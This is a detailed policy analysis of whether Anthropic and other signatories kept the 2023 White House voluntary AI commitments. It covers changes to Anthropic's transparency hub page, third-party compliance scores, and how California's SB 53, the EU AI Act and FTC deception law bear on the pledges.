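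The claim that the hub still described the work is accurate. Three versions of the page that date, or probably date, from after the hub's launch have a section on sharing information about risks and mention research on discriminatory outputs, the subjects of the two pledges that reporters named as deleted. Whether Anthropic remained committed depends on its conduct, which Wang and colleagues scored in 2025. The promise of a new section is easier to check, because anyone who knows which version of the page they are reading can look for it.

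### When Anthropic made its oldest copy

Anthropic dated the oldest version 19 November 2024 but can't have finished it before late February 2025, and it is unclear whether it shows the page before or after the removal. The 2023 White House commitments are item 04 of eight in its closing list. If this version predates the removal, item 04 is probably part of what Anthropic deleted; if not, it may be the fix that Clark announced.

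The later date seems more likely, which would mean Anthropic restored the pledges. The copy has the hub's name in its title, and according to People of Color in Tech, The Midas Project found the pledges missing after Anthropic had renamed the page. The copy could predate the removal only if Anthropic launched the renamed page with the pledges in place and removed them within days.

Section headings give a second clue. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on 15 April on the website of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, refers readers to sections of the commitments page called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" and "Security During External Testing". Both headings are in the copy stamped November 2024. By late August, Anthropic had renamed the second section "Cybersecurity During External Testing". The wording in the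 undated copy was therefore still in use about six weeks after the removal. Anthropic may have used the same headings since the hub launched, so they don't date the copy to April, but they do show that its text is not simply left over from the old page.

Anthropic cites seven of the list's eight sets in at least one "Related Commitments" line, but it never cites item 04, the 2023 commitments. This would make sense if an editor removed the 2023 commitments from the whole page and then restored them only in the list at the end. If item 04 had never left the list, Clark could have pointed The Midas Project to it, but he promised a fix instead.

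Anthropic's archive doesn't show whether the copy stamped November 2024 is from before or after the removal, because it files old versions by half-year and the earliest label covers January to June 2025. The copy is probably the file for that period. If the company saved the page as it stood at the end of the period, the copy is from after the removal, as the other evidence suggests. Anthropic appears to have removed the pledges in late February and restored a reference to them by June. Because the archive keeps only one version per half-year, anyone relying on it alone would not learn that the pledges had been removed.

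### The August 2025 copy and the promised section

The next copy has a more reliable date, because Anthropic stamped it 28 August 2025 and the text fits that date. It mentions the Economic Futures Program, a research funding scheme that Anthropic launched in June 2025, and uses the new name of the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It doesn't mention the Frontier Compliance Framework, a safety document that Anthropic published that December.

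Nearly six months after the statement to TechCrunch, item 04 was still fourth in the closing list, with the same title. The copy has no section citing where Anthropic's progress aligns with the 2023 commitments. Anthropic had revised the text above many of the 19 "Related Commitments" lines, adding, for instance, its membership of a security coalition and a description of research on the emotional effects of AI. But all 19 lines list the same frameworks as in the older copy, so none of them cites the July 2023 pledges.

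Anthropic therefore kept only part of its promise. The August copy showed that the company still counted the 2023 commitments among its own, but not which parts of its work addressed them. The live page may have included a little more. Anthropic introduced the list as a summary highlighting the "core aims" of each commitment, but its PDFs show only the titles, so the website probably had a short description under each one. Those descriptions would have explained what the White House had asked for, not what Anthropic had done about it. The company could also have added a fuller section in March and removed it before late August, though nobody appears to have reported one.

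The table pairs each commitment with the closest section of the August 2025 copy and lists the pledges Anthropic cited under that section. The last column compares Anthropic's description with the July 2023 wording.

| 2023 White House commitment | Section of the August 2025 copy | Pledges Anthropic cited there | Gap or weaker wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | Internal and External Risk Assessments | G7 code; Frontier AI Safety Commitments; Seoul AI Business Pledge | Weaker: red-teaming is among techniques that Anthropic "may employ", though it also says it tests new models before release |
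| Sharing information about risks | Information Sharing on Risks and Threats | G7 code; Frontier AI Safety Commitments; Seoul AI Business Pledge | Covers the industry forum, but not the sharing of dangerous capabilities or attempts to get around safeguards |
| Protecting model weights | The list of cybersecurity practices; Cybersecurity During External Testing | G7 code | Gap: access controls for "models", but no mention of weights or of a program to detect insider threats |
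| Rewarding people who find problems | Post-Deployment Monitoring | G7 code | None: private bounty programs cover both models and security |
| Marking AI-generated content | Transparency of AI Generation | G7 code; Seoul AI Business Pledge | No marking of Claude's voice output, which the July text may exempt |
| Publishing reports on models | Public Report on AI Systems | G7 code; Frontier AI Safety Commitments; Seoul AI Business Pledge | Weaker: a report for each new model "family"; fairness and bias are not among the listed contents |
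| Researching societal risks | Public Benefit Research and Support | G7 code; Seoul AI Business Pledge | Mentions research on discriminatory outputs, but not as a priority, and no research on privacy |
| Helping with social problems | Public Benefit Research and Support; AI Education and Professional Development | G7 code; Seoul AI Business Pledge | Little: most examples of social benefit are customers' projects |

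Every commitment has some counterpart on the page, which supports the company's claim that it was still describing the work. The bounty pledge has the closest match, since Anthropic described programs on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with outside security researchers, for finding both vulnerabilities in its models and conventional security flaws.

The match is weaker for reports on models, partly because the wording changed. In the copy stamped November 2024, Anthropic said that it published a model card or addendum "with each new model release", although its section on sexual images said that it did so only for each new model family. In April 2025 Anthropic also told the OECD that it published cards or addendums with each model release. By August the main section referred to each new model *family* release. Under the July 2023 text, companies committed to publishing a report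 on every significant new model within scope, and a family can include several models released months apart. The new wording doesn't show that Anthropic had stopped publishing reports on individual models, but it would have allowed the company to publish fewer than it had promised the White House.

The missing mention of fairness and bias matters less than it appears to because the commitments page is only one part of the hub. In April, Anthropic had referred the OECD to another part, the Model Report, for the results of its bias evaluations. It also confirmed that its public documentation covered risks such as harmful bias and discrimination. A line citing the 2023 commitments could have directed readers to that material.

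Anthropic described its red-teaming in two sections. The list of testing techniques mentions deception, fraud and incitement to violence, while the section on identifying risks covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, autonomous capabilities and discrimination. Together they include most of the risks that companies were to prioritize under the July text, but neither mentions control of physical equipment, which the July text also included.

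In the older copy, Anthropic had described Claude's output as text only, but by August Claude could also speak, which made the commitment on marking content less hypothetical. Claude's spoken answers probably need no watermark, because the July text makes an exception for assistants' default voices, but Anthropic didn't make that argument. It said that watermarking was most common for images, which Claude did not produce, and did not explain how the commitment applied to voice output.

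### What Anthropic told the G7 instead

The OECD report shows that Anthropic could have written the promised section without much trouble. In April 2025, a few weeks after the statement to TechCrunch, Anthropic answered the 39 questions in the G7's reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. In 36 of the answers it referred readers to its Transparency Hub, usually by naming the section of the commitments page. A reader can start from a question about the code and find the matching account of Anthropic's work, which is close to what the company had promised for the White House pledges.

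Many of the questions overlap with the 2023 commitments, and a few use almost the same words. The framework asks how companies limit access to "proprietary and unreleased model weights" and whether they have an insider threat detection program. A company that had answered these questions for the G7 had already done most of the work of reporting on the White House commitments, so the effort required doesn't explain the missing section. A likelier reason is that the G7 had a form and a place to publish it, while no official at the White House was asking for an equivalent.

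Anthropic answered the question about insider threats by referring to its section on cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards, but the text under that heading doesn't answer the question. Elsewhere in the form, Anthropic gave a plain "yes", for example on whether it used incident reports to identify risks. Anthropic may well have an insider threat program, and publishing the details would help the people it is meant to catch, but the company could have confirmed that the program exists without giving those details.

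Anthropic said in the OECD report that, as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, it had signed an agreement to make it easier to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to frontier AI. This goes beyond the only firm obligation in the 2023 pledge, which was to set up or join a forum. The agreement is also better evidence for Clark's claim that nothing of substance had changed than anything on the commitments page, since information sharing was one of the two subjects named in reports of the removal. Yet in August the page's section on information sharing still described the company's forum membership and left out the agreement, even though Anthropic had just been criticized for deleting the pledge.

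### The page in July 2026

Anthropic updated the page again on 23 July 2026, and the date stamp is again consistent with the text, which mentions a research fund the company announced in June. The updated page still has no section on the 2023 commitments, and none of its "Related Commitments" lines, which now number 20, cites them.

It is unconfirmed whether item 04 is still in the closing list. Anthropic shows the list collapsed, so a stored copy of the page contains the introduction but not the entries. The introduction is the same as in August 2025, which is weak evidence that the list is unchanged. The rest of the page cites each of the other seven sets from the 2025 list at least once but not item 04, so Anthropic could drop item 04 without any other visible change.

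By then Anthropic was editing the lines themselves. It had added the Trusted Tech Alliance to seven of them and "New Delhi Frontier AI Impact" to two, one of which also names the alliance. Neither name appeared on the 2025 page. Eight of the 20 lines therefore include at least one new name, and the company could have added the 2023 commitments in the same round of editing. Without a public explanation, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic decided against this or forgot the promise. Forgetting seems quite plausible after 16 months with no reporter or official known to be asking about it.

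Anthropic did not avoid all references to the White House. The page still had a line citing the Biden administration's September 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse. In both August 2025 and July 2026, it described the company's spending on cybersecurity education as part of the Pledge to America's Youth, a Trump White House initiative. However, it mentioned that pledge only in the text of the education section, and the citation line below listed only the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Because the page's citations left out commitments made to both administrations, the missing July 2023 citations are weaker evidence of political caution than they would be if the page were otherwise complete.

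Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten much of what it said about the subjects of the eight pledges. Some changes made the account stronger:

- It had begun publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it explains its decisions to continue developing and deploying models. Outside parties review the reports.
- It referred readers to the Frontier Compliance Framework for its protection of model weights, a subject it had not mentioned by name on the page in August 2025.
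- Its section on social benefit now led with programs of its own, including a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation and a fellowship scheme with an initial $150 million, where the 2025 copies had relied mostly on customers' projects.

Other changes made the page's account narrower or less definite. In August 2025 the page had described bounty programs for vulnerabilities in Anthropic's models. It now described programs for vulnerabilities in the company's classifiers, the separate systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The wording does not rule out other programs, but the July 2023 pledge concerned unsafe behavior by the AI systems themselves. The cybersecurity heading no longer mentioned insider threats.

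The text on privacy, one of the societal risks in the seventh commitment, changed the most. In the copy stamped November 2024, Anthropic said that by default it did not train its models on prompts or outputs from users or customers, including those on free accounts. In July 2026 it said that customers could opt out of model training through their account settings, so people who want to keep their conversations out of training may now have to act. The change doesn't break the 2023 pledge, which asks companies to prioritize research on protecting privacy and sets no rule about training data. But it matters more to users than the deletion of a reference, and the current page doesn't mention the earlier assurance.

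Anthropic was similarly brief about the February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. On the commitments page, it said it had updated the policy to reflect its current understanding of AI, without mentioning that it had dropped its promise to pause training. It had announced that change elsewhere, but the page is meant to show how Anthropic is meeting its voluntary commitments, and the end of one of the best known would seem to belong there.

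The archive makes such comparisons easier than they were when The Midas Project checked the page in early 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic listed three archived periods, the latest for January to June 2026, although the link under that heading repeats the label for the second half of 2025. Anthropic doesn't publish a log of changes, so readers still have to compare the versions to see what it has added or removed.

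Parts of the page now describe legal duties. Anthropic calls the Frontier Compliance Framework its compliance document for SB 53, California's law requiring large frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and for other regulations. It still describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The page no longer says that watermarking is mostly for images. Instead, Anthropic says it is preparing to comply with applicable laws on marking content by their deadlines. This is a firmer commitment than the one in the August copy, and Anthropic can't drop it by editing its website.

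## How well the signatories kept the commitments

The fullest evidence on how well the signatories kept the 2023 White House commitments comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored all sixteen companies. Anthropic got 80%, second to OpenAI's 83%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. The researchers used only evidence they had found by 31 December 2024, about two months before Anthropic removed the commitments from its transparency hub. The scores therefore show how well Anthropic was keeping the commitments shortly before the removal, but not whether its conduct changed afterwards.

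### How the researchers awarded points

A company earns one point for each of the 30 indicators only if its own public documents show that it did what the White House text asked. It earns nothing if the documents are too vague or the researchers found none. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, partly so that companies would control their own scores through what they chose to publish. They started with model cards, safety frameworks, blog posts and similar documents, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for anything they had missed. When the two scorers disagreed, the whole team discussed the indicator and settled on a score.

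Each commitment has between two and seven indicators, and every indicator counts equally toward the total. Reporting on models is therefore worth seven points and rewarding people who find problems is worth only two, although the White House did not rank one above the other.

In the July 2023 text, companies promise only to "work toward" sharing information with governments. To earn the point for this indicator, the researchers required a company to share non-public information, mainly to advance safety, through a lasting arrangement that it had actively pursued. The information had to concern safety risks, AI capabilities or attempts to get around safeguards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Palantir's software sales to the government did not qualify, nor did the more than 20 articles Salesforce had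 published. Stability AI's participation in a Senate forum on AI did not qualify either, because the company had not initiated the discussion and it was not ongoing.

This is a sensible standard for useful information sharing, but it is stricter than the commitment. A company that didn't earn the point may still have been working toward sharing information, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean it broke the commitment.

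### Which companies scored well

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%) were well ahead of most of the others. The seven companies that made the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off, so the researchers suspect the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

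The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten signatories. All six had signed in July 2023, so the forum members and the July signatories are largely the same companies. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%, below the average for companies that signed in September. Signing early therefore doesn't seem to have made much difference in itself. Forum members received two points for their membership, because they share information about risks there, but that explains at most about a fifth of the gap between members and non-members.

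The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17% in Wang and colleagues' abstract and 22.9% in their results. The higher average includes full marks for Palantir, given by default because it does not develop frontier models, while the lower one includes a zero. Ten other companies scored zero in both calculations. They may have protected their weights well without describing how, since publishing the details could help a thief.

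Bounties came next, with an average score of 34.4%, but the scoring for this pledge is too harsh. Companies could keep it by either creating new bounties or extending existing ones to AI, yet the researchers gave a separate point for each. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta did one of the two and got half marks. If either were enough, half of the sixteen companies would have kept the pledge in full.

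The results broadly agree with an article that Melissa Heikkilä wrote for MIT Technology Review on the first anniversary of the pledges. Six of the original seven companies, all except Inflection, told her what they had done. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on information sharing, bounties and public reports.

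### Where Anthropic gained and lost points

Anthropic earned 24 of the 30 points. The table gives its score on each commitment, the average for all sixteen companies and the main evidence.

| 2023 White House commitment | Anthropic's points | Average of all companies | What the researchers found for Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 35% | Internal testing, and testing with outside biosecurity experts |
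| Sharing information about risks | 4 of 4 | 53% | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum; model access for the US AI Safety Institute |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | 23% | Security controls and an insider risk program, but no stated limit on which staff can reach the weights |
| Rewarding people who find problems | 2 of 2 | 34% | An invitation-only bounty program for model safety |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | 92% | Nothing to mark, so all four points by default |
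| Publishing reports on models | 7 of 7 | 64% | The Claude 3 model card and the Claude 3.5 addendum |
| Researching societal risks | 2 of 4 | 55% | Safety research and reporting of child sexual abuse material, but nothing on privacy or on empowering a trust and safety team |
| Helping with social problems | 0 of 3 | 35% | Courses on using Claude and a public consultation, neither of which met the criteria |

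The four default points slightly inflate Anthropic's score. Without them it would have 20 of 26 points, or 77%, about level with Google and still far above the average. Anthropic's rank just behind OpenAI means little, because the two companies are one point apart and the scorers initially disagreed on nearly a quarter of all their judgments.

Reporters named two deleted pledges, one on information sharing and one on research into societal risks, and the study gives much better evidence on the first. Anthropic earned every point for information sharing. It earned half the points for research on societal risks, but none of the four indicators for that commitment covers bias or discrimination. The commitment's title mentions both, but the researchers based the indicators on a more general sentence later in the text. They also did not count Adobe's fairness research as AI safety research.

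Anthropic did receive credit under another commitment for reporting tests for discrimination and stereotyping in the Claude 3.5 addendum. Testing its own models for bias is not quite the same as prioritizing research on bias. The study therefore supports Jack Clark's claim that Anthropic was following the commitments, but the support is only indirect for the pledge on bias.

A few of the individual judgments look doubtful. A company had to test for every risk on the White House list to earn the point for red-teaming coverage. Amazon lost the point because the researchers found no evidence that it tested whether its models could copy themselves, or what they could do with tools. Anthropic received the point on evidence that mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not self-copying or tool use. It may have deserved the point anyway, since the researchers credit it elsewhere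 with reporting tests of autonomous replication.

Anthropic may have deserved a higher score on privacy. The researchers found no relevant evidence from Anthropic, but gave OpenAI the point for documents describing how it tries to minimize personal information in training and in its models' answers. Anthropic's earlier assurance that it did not train on users' conversations by default seems comparable, though it may not have been public by the end of 2024.

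The zero for helping with social problems partly reflects strict criteria. The researchers wanted work driven by public benefit, and they gave Amazon no credit for selling AI services to companies that develop drugs or manage energy use. The customer projects that Anthropic described on its commitments page would probably have failed for the same reason. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI came close with a $2 million fund, run with Microsoft, but the researchers judged that it taught people about AI's capabilities and not its nature, limitations or impact.

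### Whether the commitments page counted as evidence

For the 30 indicators, Wang and colleagues relied on model cards, blog posts, the Responsible Scaling Policy and pages from NIST and the Frontier Model Forum. They did not cite Anthropic's commitments page for any indicator, so deleting the pledges would not have lowered Anthropic's score.

However, they praised the page as an example of how companies could report on their pledges. They wrote that Anthropic listed every commitment it had made and matched each to what it had done, and recommended that all major AI companies do something similar. They cautioned that such a page shows how a company sees its own compliance, not whether it meets anyone else's standard. They cite the page as "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" and date it to 2024, which supports the title that People of Color in Tech gave for the page that preceded the hub.

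The researchers give risk assessment as an example of overlapping promises, which appears in the 2023 White House commitments, the G7 code and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The risk assessment section in the archived copies omits the White House commitments, so the researchers probably saw an earlier version that cited all three. If so, Anthropic once linked the 2023 commitments to particular parts of its work, and it deleted more than the two pledges that reporters named.

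This is not conclusive, because the researchers could have learned of the overlap elsewhere. They published in August 2025, months after the deletion, and praised the page without mentioning the deletion.

### What companies do but don't publish

A company that kept a pledge privately would score the same as one that ignored it. The researchers acknowledge this but think public evidence is a fair test, because the companies made their promises in public and had spoken in favor of transparency.

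Wang and colleagues gave Inflection zero for protecting its model weights, but their method may have missed safeguards the company had in place. In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies to ask how they were keeping their voluntary pledges, for its report *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Inflection replied on 16 January 2025 that it encrypted its weights and let only authorized staff who had passed extra background checks handle them. The reply came after Wang and colleagues' cut-off, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it, but if it is accurate, the score was wrong.

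The same reply also shows an error in Inflection's favor. Inflection received full marks for marking AI-generated content because its flagship model produces no audio or images, yet it told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system and was still researching the options. It also said it was "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models, 18 months after promising to use such experts in red-teaming.

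The researchers accepted companies' own descriptions, so an exaggerated claim could earn a point as easily as an accurate one. They also gave credit for helpful steps even if the company's other actions undermined them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

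Even a perfect score would not show that the pledges had changed anything, since a company might have done the same work without them. Google told the Brennan Center that it was building on work it had started in 2014. Amazon replied that it continued to invest in safety and security "in line with" the commitments (Schrantz, 2025), which could be true of a company that had changed nothing. Amazon still stood by the commitments on 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. OpenAI said that after making the commitments it had started a working group in the Frontier Model Forum on how AI companies could confidentially tell one another about dangerous capabilities. That is closer to evidence that a pledge had an effect, though OpenAI did not say that the pledge was the reason.

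### Pledges with nobody checking them

The White House had set up no way to monitor compliance, so Wang and colleagues had to gather this evidence themselves. They found that eight of the sixteen companies had published or otherwise discussed how they were meeting the commitments, but the accounts were often general and came without proof. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the pledge on information sharing by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave it no credit for that because they required companies to share something beyond what was already public.

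In a February 2025 report, the Brennan Center found similar problems with the AI Elections Accord, which 27 companies signed in Munich in February 2024 to limit deceptive AI content in elections. The Center had told companies by email that the report would also analyze their progress on the 2023 White House commitments, but it graded only the accord.

The accord's signatories had three opportunities to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, the accord's own website and a request from the Brennan Center. Although 85% gave Warner some information, fewer than half used either of the other two. On average, companies addressed only about two-thirds of the accord's eight commitments. The Brennan Center took their claims at face value, so these results may overstate what the companies did. Where a commitment did not apply to a company, the center marked it as not applicable, which is fairer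 than giving full marks by default.

Anthropic does not appear in the correspondence that the Brennan Center published. The file contains exchanges with twelve companies, the same number that the Brennan Center says responded, so Anthropic evidently did not reply if it received a request. It probably did receive one, because the Brennan Center wrote even to Palantir about the 2023 commitments alone. Six companies answered about those commitments: Amazon, Google, Inflection, OpenAI, Palantir and Stability AI. Anthropic had a public page about the commitments at the time and may have thought that was enough. As a result, there is no letter from January 2025, a few weeks before the deletion, in which Anthropic accounts for each pledge.

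Wang and colleagues also criticize the White House for asking much the same of companies in very different businesses, and Palantir's reply supports this criticism. Palantir said that most of the commitments were designed for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend, and that developing such models was not its main business. The researchers recommend matching pledges to a company's role and stating what evidence would show that it had kept them. They think the White House partly did this in its September 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which Anthropic left on its page.

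The Brennan Center goes further, proposing that signatories pay into a shared fund for independent audits, supervised by experts from universities and civil society. Auditors could examine evidence that a company has good reason not to publish, such as how it protects its model weights. That would address the main weakness of scoring companies from public documents, though only for companies that agreed to give the auditors access.

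## Whether the 2023 commitments outlast the administration that obtained them

When Anthropic removed the 2023 White House commitments from its transparency hub in early 2025, The Midas Project objected that the pledges had no time limit and did not depend on the president's party. The White House text contains nothing about elections or a change of president, so the objection was right about party. It was only partly right about the time limit, because the text gives no end date but does include a condition under which the commitments end.

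### The duration clause

In the introduction to the July 2023 text, the White House wrote that the companies "intend these voluntary commitments to remain in effect" until "regulations covering substantially the same ...". The September version includes the same sentence.

At least one law firm took this to mean federal regulations. In its 2023 client note *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, Morrison Foerster called it "an open question" when federal regulators would act, because US legislators were still gathering information and were not close to a national AI law. The same passage mentions the EU's draft AI Act and China's new rules on generative AI only as a contrast with Washington.

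The wording leaves more than the timing open. The companies stated an intention, which they could later change without having lied. The regulations need only cover the same issues, so a law weaker than the pledge could still end it. The sentence also refers to the eight commitments together, so it is unclear whether a law on model weights would end the pledge on weights or end nothing until other laws covered the remaining subjects.

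No federal rule has clearly met the condition. Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closest, because it told the Department of Commerce to require reports on large AI models and computing clusters, but the department never finished the rule. The Biden administration evidently did not think the order had ended the pledges, since it announced Apple as the sixteenth company to join them nine months after the order. Trump has since revoked the order, and his administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

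### Which pledges binding law now covers

California and the European Union have been more active. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must explain in the framework how they test for dangerous capabilities, use outside evaluators and secure unreleased model weights. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

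The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can fine companies that don't comply.

Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". These probably include the EU's, because the framework covers harmful manipulation, which is a risk in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models but is not part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

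The table sets these rules beside the eight commitments. The last column follows Anthropic's own summary of its framework.

| 2023 White House commitment | SB 53 | EU rules | Frontier Compliance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | Company must describe and follow its own testing for catastrophic risks | Adversarial testing of the most capable models | Assessment of weapons, cyber offense, sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
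| Sharing information about risks | Incident reports to the state | Incident reports to the EU's AI Office | Response to safety incidents |
| Protecting model weights | Company must describe and follow its own security practices for unreleased weights | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models | Protection of model weights |
| Rewarding people who find problems | Nothing | No specific duty | Not in the summary |
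| Marking AI-generated content | Nothing | Machine-readable marking of synthetic content, including text | Not in the summary |
| Publishing reports on models | Public report with each new frontier model | Technical documentation, mostly for regulators and other developers | Not in the summary |
| Researching societal risks | Nothing | No duty to do research | Harmful manipulation only |
| Helping with social problems | Nothing | Nothing | Not in the summary |

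SB 53 and the White House commitments overlap most on red-teaming, model weights and public reports, but the duties differ even there. SB 53 covers catastrophes, broadly incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The White House also wanted companies to test for bias and discrimination, and to discuss fairness in their reports. SB 53 lets each company write its own security practices for model weights. The White House similarly asked each company to protect weights as it protected its own trade secrets, but a company now breaks the law if it ignores the practices it wrote.

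SB 53 also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days, along with a justification. Anthropic therefore could not make such a change to its compliance framework without notice, as it did when it edited its commitments page in early 2025. The rule does not cover voluntary pledges, so SB 53 does not prevent Anthropic from editing that page the same way again.

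The law partly covers one of the two pledges that reporters named as deleted. Companies must report incidents to California and the EU, but neither set of rules requires them to warn each other, which the 2023 text envisaged. No law in the table requires research on bias and discrimination, the pledge whose removal drew the most attention.

### Whether state or foreign law counts

These laws arguably count because the White House wrote "regulations" without specifying a country or level of government, and both sets of rules bind Anthropic. A company is also unlikely to test separate versions of its model for Europe and the United States, so a European rule can protect Americans too. If the clause was meant to let voluntary promises lapse once a legislature had made them compulsory, it should not matter much which legislature did so.

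The context suggests a narrower meaning. Biden's White House presented the commitments as a stopgap until Congress acted. Counting any foreign law would also lead to the strange conclusion that the pledges ended less than a month after the companies made them, when China's rules on generative AI, which cover discrimination and labeling among other things, took effect in August 2023. Counting foreign law only when it binds the company in question avoids that problem, but the same commitments would then expire at different times for different companies, and nothing in the text suggests such an arrangement.

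State law has a better claim, because SB 53 is American law and applies to most frontier companies. But it may be less durable than a federal statute. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, according to the machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. The Federal Trade Commission has also suggested that federal law may displace some state rules. Its policy statement, proposed on 1 July 2026, argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers its AI's answers away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law, according to the law firm Steptoe. That theory threatens SB 53, which is mainly about safety procedures, less than it threatens state laws on biased outputs. If Congress did override SB 53, the duration clause would not revive a pledge that SB 53 had ended, so a company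 could be bound by neither.

The federal reading is the more natural one, and under it all eight commitments are still in effect. Even if every binding law counts, California and the EU require nothing comparable on three of the eight subjects (bounties, research into societal risks and help with social problems), so their laws can hardly be said to cover "substantially the same issues".

Anthropic's behavior fits this conclusion only loosely, because the company doesn't treat regulation as a reason to give up voluntary policies in general. It presents its Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of best practice, even where the policy goes beyond the law.

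### What a new president can do to a company's promise

Trump could revoke Executive Order 14110, but he has no similar power over a company's statement about itself. The White House introduced the 2023 text as a list of commitments "that companies are making", without saying to whom. If the companies made the commitments to the public, a later administration can't release them. If they made them to the White House, Trump could presumably have released the companies, but neither of his January 2025 orders did so.

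Trump could change what companies gained by keeping the commitments. Brookings' *AI policy directions in the new Trump administration* (2024) predicted that the new White House might take a different view of voluntary frameworks, which could affect how it interpreted the July 2023 commitments. A government can stop asking about a pledge or ask for different ones. It can also consider a company's public positions when it awards contracts, which gives companies a reason to follow preferences it cannot enforce.

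The Carnegie Endowment's *What's Next for U.S. AI Policy?* (2024) argued that repealing Biden's order would make the voluntary commitments more important. It said companies were unlikely to back away from them, because practices such as security testing of unreleased systems were essential for both business and policy reasons. It expected less pressure for transparency about how companies governed themselves and about third-party audits.

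Two months later Anthropic deleted its references to the commitments but still described the work, roughly as this forecast implied. Testing, which had commercial value, continued, while the company said less publicly about the pledges. The forecast looks worse on audits, because in September 2026 Trump himself asked companies to hire external auditors.

Nicol Turner Lee made a different prediction in comments to FedScoop after the election. She thought the new administration was already close to some companies, and that others might not "be invited or asked to return to the table". Five of the 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments signed Trump's 2026 accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had stood with Biden in July 2023, did not sign. xAI signed, though it had never joined the 2023 commitments. This is consistent with her prediction, but the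 accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models, and several of the 2023 companies that did not sign, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are not leading developers of those models.

### What the Federal Trade Commission would have to prove

Because the commitments are not a contract, the FTC could act only if Anthropic had misled people about them. In 2023 the law firm Kelley Drye made the case for such enforcement in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*. Senior officials from each company had publicly affirmed the commitments at the White House, and some companies had repeated them on their websites. The firm conceded that many of the promises were vague or concerned the future, but thought the FTC could already act on the pledges to test models and to report their capabilities and limitations.

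The Federal Trade Commission's main precedents for enforcing commitments like these were cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programs, under which companies could transfer Europeans' personal data to the United States. Those programs were also voluntary, but false claims about them were easier to prove because a company either had a current certification or did not. The White House kept no register for its commitments, and showing that a company had failed to prioritize research on bias would require deciding what counts as prioritizing it.

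The FTC has used the same test for deception since 1984, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decisions. The commission restated this standard in its July 2026 proposal, the law firm Reed Smith notes. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. It also looks at the "net impression" a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so careful phrasing doesn't always protect a company.

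In 2023 Anthropic stated an intention to follow the White House commitments, and deleting them from its transparency hub would have left it making fewer current claims about them. But in March 2025 Jack Clark told The Midas Project that the company still followed them, as People of Color in Tech reported, and evidence could show that claim to be false. An informal post on X could count as a company commitment. The FTC has warned AI companies that they must keep commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. However, that warning concerned promises about customers' data, and Clark was answering a watchdog about safety pledges.

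The commission would then need evidence that Anthropic was not following the commitments. Wang and colleagues' scores suggest that it was following most of them, and its lowest scores are for loosely worded pledges where failure is hard to define. The deletion would also be weak evidence, because Anthropic kept describing its work on the two subjects that reporters named.

Materiality is probably the harder part. The FTC would have to argue that customers chose Claude partly because Anthropic said it followed these pledges. That is more plausible for Anthropic, which presents itself as concerned with safety, than for a chipmaker like Nvidia. But few customers are likely to have seen Clark's post, and even fewer are likely to have bought a subscription because of it.

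Recent FTC cases have involved more tangible claims. The law blog Inside Privacy describes two from the agency's current leadership. Workado had advertised its AI detector as "98 percent accurate" when independent testing showed much lower accuracy, and Cleo AI agreed to pay $17 million over allegedly misleading promises of quick cash advances. Customers could check these claims by measuring the accuracy or counting the money they received. A breach of the 2023 pledges would be harder to show, except perhaps a failure to publish a report on a new model.

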